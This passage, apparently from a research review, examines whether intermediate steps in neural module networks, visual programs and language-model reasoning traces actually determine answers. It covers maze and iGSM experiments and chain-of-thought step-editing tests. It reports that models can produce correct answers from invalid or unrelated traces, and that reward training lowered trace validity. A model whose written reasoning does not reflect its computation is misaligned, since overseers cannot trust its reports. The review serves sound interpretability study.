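| Graph counter, isolated words and pretraining | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

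LXMERT without any modules scored 71.7 percent on the same data. The network with the flexible counter nearly equalled it, and a developer who compared only accuracies would choose that network from the table. But its modules had the worst outputs. Only 6.9 percent of the boxes they selected, pooled across all examples, were correct, compared with 34 percent for the best combination.

The counters differ in what information they receive. The flexible one multiplies each box's feature vector by the box's probability, sums the results and uses a small neural network to convert the sum to a number. When it does part of the work of `find` and `filter`, the training signal gives those modules little guidance. In one example, `find` assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still output the correct total of three.

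The adding counter receives only the probabilities, so if the total is wrong, training has to correct the modules that produced them. This counter raised F1 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by almost 3 points, partly because overlapping boxes around one object can inflate the total. The graph counter, a compromise, treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and discount improbable ones, using fewer than 300 parameters and no image features. It recovered part of the lost accuracy while keeping the same F1.

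A second cause is that information leaks between words, which lets `find` do the work of `filter` as well. Subramanian and colleagues call this collapsing two steps into one module. To address it, they compute each module's input from its own words alone. In one example, `find[llamas]` in the ordinary network selected none of the llamas in the photographs, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and no llama was eating. With isolated words, it selected the right boxes. But isolating the words lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so some of the leaked context had been helping the network to answer.

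The other remedy trains the modules on labelled steps. GQA is a dataset of questions about photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. The researchers took questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs need only `find` and `filter`, and pretrained those two modules to give high probabilities to the right boxes as well as to produce the right answer. The main training that followed used answers alone. Pretraining raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, and combining it with isolated words gave the highest score, 0.47.

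The difference between 0.11 and 0.47 depends partly on how the scores are averaged, and Subramanian and colleagues report three alternatives.

| Way of scoring | Flexible counter | Best combination | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Pool all boxes from all examples | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over every use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, no precision penalty for near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

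The best combination leads under every method, but by margins that vary from 0.16 to 0.37. It also stays well below the upper bound, so even after every remedy, a reader could not rely on `find` to have located the named objects.

### The text network

On DROP, the network trained on answers and programs had an answer score of 65.3 (F1 out of 100) and a module score of 11.2 (lower is better). The researchers then added training labels, generated by heuristic rules rather than by hand, for `find-num` and `find-date`, two modules that pick out the numbers and dates belonging to an event. The module score improved to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly to 65.7. Modules without labels of their own also improved, with `find` going from 13.7 to 7.6 and `filter` from 16.9 to 10.7. A likely reason is that `find-num` works on the output of `find`, so training `find-num` to be correct also pushes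 `find` to produce correct outputs.

The set of available modules also affects whether each module's output is correct. The program for the longest touchdown is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`, where `find` should return every touchdown and `find-max-num` should pick the longest. If a designer leaves out `find-max-num`, the program becomes `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to return only the longest touchdown to get the answer right. Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules and report that the module score worsened to 8.4. That is worse than the 6.5 of the network with labelled outputs but better than the 11.2 of the network without labelled outputs, so the evidence that missing modules make outputs less accurate is weaker than their description suggests.

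They also tested `extract-answer`, the bypass that predicts an answer directly from the passage, in networks trained without program labels. Removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Like the flexible counter, `extract-answer` improved the answers while making the other modules worse.

### Doing the wrong job or doing the right job badly

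A module can score low for reasons other than a wrong label. In the image network, `find` had an average F1 of 0.71 for dogs, 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Dogs are common in NLVR2 and safety pins are rare, so the module may be doing what its name indicates without having learned what a safety pin looks like. Scores are also low for small objects and for things without clear edges, such as grass and water, because people find them hard to enclose in a box.

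The text score has the same ambiguity. The module that put 98 percent of its attention on the longest touchdown scored 9.2. A module that spread 14 percent evenly over the three touchdowns and put the other 86 percent on irrelevant words would get the same score. The first module does the step meant for `find-max-num`, while the second is bad at finding touchdowns, so they would need different fixes.

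Isolating the words is one remedy that helps to separate the two explanations. It gives `find` less information than before, so the rise in its F1 from 0.31 to 0.38 is hard to attribute to greater skill. The rise suggests instead that the other words had been changing what `find` looked for. Pretraining does not separate the explanations, because it teaches a module both what its job is and how to recognise more objects.

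*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on DROP. The method pairs questions that share a step. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both require `find[field goal]`, so that step should give the same output for both. In an ordinary network the outputs may differ, because the vector for "field goal" also reflects the rest of the question. Gupta and colleagues add a training penalty that grows with the difference between the two outputs. The penalty does not require a label for the correct output or even an answer to the second question, so they can also generate partner questions from a template, such as "What were the field goals?"

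The training pairs included some already in the dataset, some built from templates, and some in which another model wrote the second question. Training on all three kinds improved the module score from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. The score for `find` improved from 14.3 to 4.4 and the score for `filter` from 21.0 to 5.7. These figures come from a different subset of DROP than the 11.2 and 6.5 above, so they are not directly comparable. The penalty doesn't indicate which words describe a field goal, so most of the improvement probably came from an ability that the network already had but was using for a different purpose.

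A smaller experiment on questions about maximums, minimums and counts supports this reading.

| Questions with constructed partners | Answer F1, maximum and minimum | Answer F1, count | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and count | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without the penalty, `find[field goal]` tended to return only the longest or shortest field goal when the question asked for one. This did not hurt answers to those questions, whose scores changed little as the module score fell from 110.4 to 25.9. It did hurt answers to count questions, which need `find` to return all the field goals. When only maximum and count questions had partners, the network could still reduce the penalty by returning the longest field goal for both a maximum question and its partner.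 This is the same kind of ambiguity as a reasoning shortcut, and it became much rarer only when the pairs linked all three types of question. Consistency alone does not guarantee a correct `find`, because a module that always returned the same wrong words would incur no penalty.

### Whether better modules generalise better

If modules do what their names say, a developer should be able to combine them in new ways. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on DROP by training the text network on questions that need a maximum or a greater-than comparison and testing it on questions that need a minimum or a less-than comparison, with correct programs supplied. The network's answer score was 32.3 when it was trained without labelled module outputs and 78.3 when it was trained with them. A collapsed module would explain the low score. If `find[touchdown]` has learned to return the longest touchdown,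 then asking for the minimum of its output gives the longest one again. But the labels also gave the network extra training on numbers and dates, which may account for some of the 46-point gain.

On NLVR2, they found no such benefit. They tried three splits. The test programs were longer than the training programs in the first, contained more `filter` modules in the second, and combined `filter` with `with-relation` for the first time in the third. The network with the worst module outputs tended to generalise best. It had the flexible counter, so it may have answered many questions with little use of the program, which would make new programs easy to handle. If so, good performance on new combinations is not reliable evidence that the steps mean what their names indicate.

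Gupta and colleagues' results agree with the DROP experiment. When the model was given correct programs, the paired penalty raised the answer score from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that apply a maximum or minimum to a filtered set, a combination missing from training. On unfamiliar arithmetic programs, the score rose from 42.1 to 54.7.

### Whether the answer depends on the outputs

Comparing a step with human annotations checks its content. Testing whether the answer depends on that content requires changing it and running the rest of the program. Subramanian and colleagues report no such experiment in the main text or appendices. They argue instead from how the modules connect, and the strength of that argument depends on the counter.

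Suppose `find` gave every box the same probability in a network with the flexible counter. The counter would then receive the sum of all the boxes' feature vectors, scaled by a constant. LXMERT has already mixed information from the sentence into those vectors, so the counter could in principle recover the right number from their sum. `find` would play no causal role in the answer, and the image features would be a partial bypass. The F1 of 0.11 may therefore reflect modules that do the wrong job, modules that are hardly necessary for the answer, or both.

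With the adding counter, the count depends only on the modules' outputs, but whether it depends on a particular module varies with the intervention. In `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, `filter` multiplies the probabilities it receives by its own values. If an experimenter sets every output of `find` to 0, the count becomes 0, so `find` is necessary under that change. If the experimenter sets every output of `find` to 1, the count depends on `filter` alone. A `filter[black]` that has learned to pick out black dogs would then still give the right count, and `find` would be unnecessary.

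### What human readers notice

Annotating every module output takes expert time. An easier method is to show people the trace and ask them whether it makes sense. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) did this in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. It can choose its own sequence of modules or learn the sequence from expert examples. They compared both versions with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no named modules.

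Crowdworkers saw 200 examples from each system, with the words and image regions the system attended to at each step, and rated how clear the reasoning was from 1 to 4. In other trials, people saw 100 successes and 100 failures from each system without the final answers. They predicted whether the system had answered each one correctly, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| System | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | Accuracy (%) |
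|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Modules, own sequences | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found the modular traces much clearer than MAC's, but they predicted success and failure reliably better than chance only for the version that chose its own sequences. The version they rated clearest had the lowest prediction score, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the experts' sequences without solving the problem that way. The ranges for the two modular versions overlap, so the difference between their prediction scores could be due to chance.

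The clarity ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Predicting failures is a harder test for a trace to pass, but it does not separately test whether the answer depends on the steps or whether the steps mean what they are supposed to mean. A person could work out the right answer from the picture, see that the wrong objects are highlighted and guess that the system failed. This works whenever bad-looking steps and wrong answers tend to occur together, whatever the reason. Hu and colleagues' answer module also reads image features, so it can partly bypass the steps, as the flexible counter can.

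### Programs written by language models

In more recent systems, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model writes a program for each question, and the program calls pretrained vision models. An object detector in such a system was trained on labelled objects, so it had less opportunity to learn to perform another module's task. However, the program itself may be wrong, a possibility that Subramanian and colleagues ruled out by supplying the program.

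Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) checked programs that had given right answers and reported in the abstract of *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* that 33 percent were incorrect. In a later evaluation, two experienced programmers graded 100 such programs and rated 77 fully correct. Panagopoulou and colleagues then used one model to write descriptions of test images with expected answers and another to generate the images, and chose the candidate program that passed the most tests. Of 100 right answers obtained this way, 86 came from fully correct programs. The grades cover only the logic of the code, so a program can be rated fully correct even if its detector returns the wrong boxes.

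In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted VisProg's errors by hand in 100 random examples from each of three datasets, including NLVR2, and found that most came from the vision models and very few from the programs. They then trained the vision models using only final answers as labels, replacing each hard choice in the program with probabilities so that the training signal could reach every step. Accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 73.6 to 81.2 percent, and errors traced to the vision models became less common.

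That analysis could still miss a collapsed module. It covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out cases where a vision model returns the wrong output but the final answer is right. The collapse that Subramanian and colleagues measured also came from training on answers alone. One of Wan and colleagues' examples shows where a collapse could happen. For a question about what a large door is made of, the program locates the door, crops the image to it, and asks a question-answering model "What kind of material is used to make the large door?" That is almost the original question, so the model might well answer it from the uncropped image, and the step that locates the door could be unnecessary.

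ViperGPT's language model imitates example programs that included an explicit bypass, a line that puts the question directly to a vision-language model if another part of the program fails, for instance because the detector finds no object. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) reports that accuracy on GQA fell from 47.3 to 26.0 percent without these lines. Many of ViperGPT's right answers therefore did not come from the named steps alone. When there is no fallback, the steps can matter a great deal. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) found that an incorrect program reduced ViperGPT's accuracy on one addition task to almost zero.

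Some current models write their reasoning as text and attach coordinates to the objects they mention, which allows a check much like the one on `find`. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), people judged that 72.8 percent of one model's coordinates referred accurately to the region described. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models that crop images as they reason, and uses another model to judge whether the visual evidence supports the answer. Neither check tests whether changing a step changes the answer.

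*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) scores both where a model locates the target and how it answers the question, using pictures with many similar objects. When models located the target correctly, they still answered only 34.8 to 53.3 percent of the questions correctly. Answer accuracy was 1.7 to 17.1 points higher when the location was correct, but the paper does not treat this as cause and effect, because questions may also be harder to answer in pictures where the target is hard to locate.

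An experimenter can avoid that problem by supplying the correct output. *DeSpatial* (2026) describes such a test for an agent that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes. The test replaces the perception module's output with annotated objects and their positions, leaves the agent to choose the relevant objects and do the calculations, and scores all 4,030 questions. If an answer changes after the replacement, and the agent's choices do not otherwise vary from run to run, the answer depended on the perception module's output. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the original output may already have been right or the agent may not have used it. In two of the questions, the agent never requested the scene data. The annotations also contain errors, so an agent that reasons perfectly from them can still be wrong about the scene.

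## Training language models on traces a program can check

Checking a written sentence against a gold label is harder than checking a module's output, because a step has many correct wordings. Researchers can avoid this problem with artificial tasks in which a program writes the correct traces. They train a language model on those traces, and a second program checks every step the model writes. They can also train other models on wrong traces and measure how much worse those models' answers are.

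### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The prompt gives the start, the goal and the walls. The model writes a trace and then a plan, which is correct if every move goes to a neighbouring free cell and the last one reaches the goal.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. Each open cell has a score *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* estimates the moves remaining, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2,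 5), a trace might begin like this:

```
create 1 3 c0 c3     add the start to the open list (g = 0, h = 3)
close  1 3 c0 c3     move it to the closed list
create 1 4 c1 c2     add a free neighbour (g = 1, h = 2)
```

The checking program repeats these operations on its own lists. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that is not a neighbour, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace if the resulting path differs from the plan the model then writes.

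Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7 percent of its correct plans followed a valid trace. For another, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent. Nearly a fifth of that model's correct plans therefore followed an invalid trace, although every trace in its training data was valid.

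In a separate experiment, correct plans were less likely to have valid traces on harder mazes. The training traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 percent of correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8 percent did, and the share of plans that were correct fell from 67.8 to 16.2 percent.

In 8.2 percent of its responses across five sets of test mazes, the model trained on loop-free mazes wrote a trace that followed the rules of A* and then a plan that differed from the path in the trace. These errors bear on whether the plan depends on the trace, because the model cannot simply have copied the plan from it.

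### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but received the search trace of an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. The table gives the percentage of plans that were correct, including those from Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 loop-free mazes.

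| Model and test mazes | Trained on plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, loop-free | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, random walls | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors (unfamiliar) | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like (unfamiliar) | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Swapped traces raised the small loop-free model's accuracy by 73 points over no trace. These traces described other mazes, so their meaning cannot explain the gain. They may have taught the model general facts about the grid, such as which coordinates are neighbours. Writing more tokens also gives a model more opportunity to compute, whatever the tokens are. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites Pfau and colleagues, whose model lost little accuracy when it wrote repeated filler tokens instead of reasoning, on a task whose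 parts it could compute in parallel. The maze experiment does not separate these explanations.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces worked worse than training on either kind alone. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy was 64.7 percent when a quarter of the traces were swapped and 60.0 percent when three quarters were, but it recovered when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than semantic correctness. The mixture may also prevent a model from learning either to rely on the trace or to ignore it. If so, the lower accuracy would suggest that models trained only on correct traces do use the content of those traces.

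The Qwen3-8B results give less support to the idea that irrelevant traces help. Training on plans alone raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 1.3 to 99.7 percent, while training with swapped traces raised it to 98.0 percent, so the swapped traces added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because accuracy rose with swapped traces. Correct traces helped considerably on the unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, but not on the cave-like ones. The researchers note that Qwen may have been exposed to maze problems before.

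The small models were also trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans. For the model trained on random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct plans that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. For the loop-free model, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and the share of valid traces hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make traces less valid, but does not always.

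### A word problem and its dependency graph

School mathematics is closer to what people ask of language models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, uses iGSM, a generator of word problems that Ye and colleagues built to study how language models learn to reason. The generator records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check a trace exactly.

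The problems are grammatical but absurd. In one, each manatee has 18 ileums (part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ileums. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

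| Symbol | Quantity | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Ileums per manatee | (given) | 18 |
| *A* | Manatees per salt marsh | *w* | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| *Q* | Salivary glands per manatee | *A* | 21 |
| *m* | Organs per manatee | *Q*, *w* | 21 + 18 = 39, so 16 |
| *z* | Organs per salt marsh | *A*, *m* | 21 × 16 = 336, so 14 |

In the dependency graph, arrows run to each quantity from the quantities in its "depends on" column. No arrow leads from the walruses towards the answer, so a correct trace can leave them out. The problem doesn't mention *m*, so the model has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ileums plus its salivary glands. This problem needs five operations, and harder ones need more.

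A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. It defines every symbol before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph requires.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. It ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model writes *m* = *A* + *w* instead of *m* = *Q* + *w*. *A* and *Q* are both 21, so *m* is still 16 and the answer is still 14. But the step fails the second check. It adds manatees per marsh to ileums per manatee, which is not a count of anything. If the problem gave each manatee 5 salivary glands, the correct value of *m* would be 0, but the model's step would still produce 16.

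The checks also miss some errors because they ignore how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace counts as valid because the model used the required inputs and did the arithmetic correctly, but its answer was 22 instead of 20.

### Right answers after invalid derivations

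Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They tested each model on 4,096 new problems per level, including levels beyond the training range. These are the results for the model trained only on valid traces.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
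| Invalid traces among these that fail only the semantic checks | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

A trace fails only the semantic checks if it is readable, defines its symbols and gets the arithmetic right, but does not match the problem. A person who read such a trace without comparing it with the problem would find no mistake. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces that preceded correct answers failed only the semantic checks. Most of the others did not parse, for instance because they used an undefined symbol, and none contained an arithmetic error. Doubling the length of training changed the results little.

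These figures probably do not show that the model reached its answers without using the trace. At 23 operations, 377 of the invalid traces had a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the mistake did not change the value, as in the manatee example, and in another 119, the wrong value was later multiplied by zero. Zeros are so common in iGSM that always answering 0 would be correct about 15 percent of the time. A model that computed its answer entirely from its written values would also produce such cases, and looking only at correct answers selects the errors that happened to cancel out.

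Validity also remains a good predictor of whether the answer is correct. In the counts Puduppully and colleagues report for 23 operations, 94 percent of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32 percent of invalid ones.

A failed check does not show whether the model read the wrong quantity or wrote the wrong symbol. In the manatee example, the model may have added *A*, in which case the step is wrong about the problem but correctly describes what the model did. Or it may have used the value of *Q* and written *A* by mistake, in which case the step is mislabelled. The checker fails the step in both cases because it compares the trace with the problem.

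### Shuffled, swapped and missing traces

To find out what makes a trace useful, Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on altered traces. For the shuffled versions, they randomly reordered all the tokens in the first 10, 30 or more percent of each trace's sentences as a single block and left the later sentences intact. The models learned to write such unreadable blocks, so none of their traces was valid.

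| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% of sentences shuffled | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All sentences shuffled | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped between problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

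The comparison with no trace is the most informative. At 15 operations, the model trained on traces with 30 percent of their sentences shuffled was 50 points more accurate than the model without a trace. Its traces were useful even though none was a valid derivation. The model trained on swapped traces was about 5 points less accurate than the model without a trace. Two runs of the same training recipe differed by 10 points at 23 operations, so the 5-point gap may be noise, but there is no sign that swapped traces helped. Swapping traces only between problems with the same number of operations made no difference.

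The swapped model, which always writes about a different problem, answered 81.7 percent of problems correctly across the whole training range. The model without a trace answered 87.6 percent correctly, and without this baseline the swapped model's accuracy can look misleadingly impressive. Most of the problems were short, and both models solved nearly all problems of up to four operations.

The shuffled blocks seem to have stored intermediate results. In one trace, the first readable sentences used symbols whose values, 13 and 22, appeared only in the shuffled block, and both values were correct. In another, a readable sentence used 5 from the block instead of the correct 19, and the error carried through to the final answer. If these models do depend on the block, a person reading the trace can follow only part of what produced the answer. To confirm that they depend on it, an experimenter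 would have to change a number in the block and let the model continue.

These results do not show that meaning is dispensable. When 30 percent of the sentences are shuffled, about 71 percent of the tokens stay in order, and the model writes readable steps in that part. The checker rejects the whole trace because of the shuffled block at the start. The shuffled steps are also the easiest to do without, because a derivation has to begin with values stated in the problem, which the model can reread there. When everything is shuffled, accuracy is lower than with no trace. Part of that loss may be a formatting failure, because models trained on heavily shuffled traces mostly failed to finish writing on problems beyond the training range.

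Swapped traces helped the small maze models but not the iGSM models. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because unfamiliar mazes rearrange the same grid, whereas harder iGSM problems require more operations in sequence. Their explanation is consistent with the limit on opaque serial depth, which restricts a model only on longer problems.

### Leaving out what the question does not need

Ye and colleagues observed that models trained on iGSM produce minimal traces, which compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. But every trace in their training data was also minimal. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the share of minimal traces at 15 operations fell from 99.9 to 40.2 percent.

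They also changed the question in a problem while keeping the rest of the text. In training, the question always asks about the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, so a model could appear to select the relevant steps by always computing towards the end. If the manatee problem asked only for salivary glands, such a model would also compute organs. After the change, the share of correct answers at 20 operations whose traces contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in problems with more irrelevant statements. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

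Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the standard test cannot distinguish minimality from planning. Their evidence supports that, but the models still produced minimal traces for more than 90 percent of the new questions they answered correctly. They had therefore learned more than to always compute towards the end of the graph, even if they selected steps less reliably than the standard test suggested.

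### Wrong traces in pretrained models

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar comparison on questions about short texts. In one text, a man worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question asks where else he worked during his time at the university. A correct trace classifies the question (here, as one about "during") and then retrieves the relevant fact (the museum job). An incorrect trace has the wrong class and the wrong fact. The final answer is correct in both kinds of training data.

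The researchers fine-tuned models on three datasets: CoTemp (questions about overlapping dates), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (simple reasoning exercises). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
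| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces did better than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in the other four. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that semantically correct traces do not necessarily improve answers. They also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of test problems.

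Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about whether a trace must be correct to be useful, because neither correct nor incorrect traces helped much. Training on correct traces beat training on answers alone by more than one point only for Qwen on MARCO. Looking up one fact in a short text may not require any written steps.

The two kinds of training also differed less than their names suggest. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B still retrieved the right fact in 73.6 percent of its CoTemp traces, compared with 79.4 percent after training on correct ones. On MARCO, both models retrieved the right text more often after training on incorrect traces. The traces of models trained this way may therefore have contained much of the information needed for the answer. A statistical test on these models found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. This result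 does not establish that the two are independent, although Bhambri and colleagues interpret it that way.

They also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace from CoTemp. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but readers found these traces the hardest to follow. Readers also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, giving the R1 traces 3.31 out of 5 and the short, correct traces 4.86. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

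Misra, Vinod and Dai found a larger effect with school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). They inserted errors into worked solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated the later steps to match. A model with one billion parameters scored 43.6 percent after fine-tuning on correct solutions and an average of 13.8 percent after fine-tuning only on corrupted ones. This average includes training sets with wrong final answers. Scores fell least when the training data paired wrong traces with right answers and most when it paired right traces with wrong answers.

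Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought accuracy back to about 60 percent, regardless of how corrupted the earlier training had been. Accuracy reached 69.3 percent when the model started from eight short examples with wrong sums, compared with 35.0 percent when it had no examples. Misra and colleagues infer that the examples teach the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Their scores measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the traces also became valid.

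Larger sets of model-written reasoning give similar results, but here "incorrect" means only that the final answer is wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on such traces kept most of the improvement that traces with right answers gave. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), they can work better than correct solutions written by people, possibly because they resemble what the model would write itself. A trace with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of valid steps, so neither result implies that the steps can be meaningless.

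### Whether to read the tokens as thoughts

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the maze and question-answering experiments to argue that people should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as its thoughts. For example, when DeepSeek R1 writes "aha", a reader may infer a sudden insight, but the model may only be imitating how people write. The paper cites a study by Palod and colleagues in which people who saw a trace became more likely to accept a wrong answer. It recommends verifying the answer itself where trust matters.

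Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that the tokens improve performance and can be meaningful to people, but they argue that the tokens need not be meaningful and that any match with the model's computation may be accidental. They exempt calls to outside tools, which must be in a form the tool can process, and they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model.

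The experiments support the claim that useful tokens need not be readable, but give less support to the suggestion that readable tokens match the computation only by accident. Valmeekam and colleagues deliberately broke the link between trace and problem. This shows that a model can learn meaningless traces, but not that models trained on ordinary text do. An invalid trace can also accurately report what a model did, as when the pencil model wrote 15 and used it. Puduppully and colleagues say that they do not measure causal faithfulness and that their models are too small and artificial for direct conclusions about frontier systems.

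Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The limit on opaque serial depth provides part of such a theory, although it does not require the tokens to be readable.

The strongest evidence that content matters comes from problems longer than those in training. At 20 operations, the iGSM model trained on clean traces answered 83.3 percent correctly. The model trained on swapped traces scored 16.5 percent and the one trained without traces scored 18.0 percent, both close to what a model would get by always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace's semantics seem to matter for generalisation. The model trained on traces with 10 percent of their sentences shuffled did as well as the one trained on clean traces, so the useful content did not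 have to form a complete derivation that a person could follow.

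## Editing the steps and watching the answer

The maze and iGSM experiments changed the models' training data, whereas a step-editing test changes the text that a trained model has just written. The experimenter deletes, truncates or corrupts some of the steps, asks for the answer again and records whether it changes. The simplest versions need neither gold labels nor access to the model's internals, so researchers can run them on commercial systems.

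### Five edits to the pencil problem

Suppose the model has written "3 boxes of 4 make 12" and "12 − 5 = 7", and has answered 7. Four of the five tests below come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. The largest model in the study had 175 billion parameters and is now several generations out of date, but researchers still use the tests.

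In the **early answering** test, the experimenter cuts the trace off before or after its first sentence and immediately asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 7 with no sentences, researchers infer that the reasoning was post-hoc. If the answer changes, they infer that the missing sentences contributed to the original answer. If a model can do both calculations without writing them, its reasoning will look post-hoc even if it normally uses the sentences it writes.

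**Adding mistakes.** The experimenter changes the 12 to 15 and lets the model write the rest of the trace. An answer of 10 suggests that the model used the altered number. Researchers usually take an answer of 7 to mean that the model did not use its written reasoning, but the model may instead have corrected the mistake, perhaps without stating the correction.

The test can also miss the effect of an edit when the question is multiple choice, as an example from Lanham and colleagues shows. In an algebra question, 30 percent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the people have at least four. After an edit changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The option nearest to 6 was 7.2. Had the model picked it, the test would have recorded no effect, although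 the model had used the altered number.

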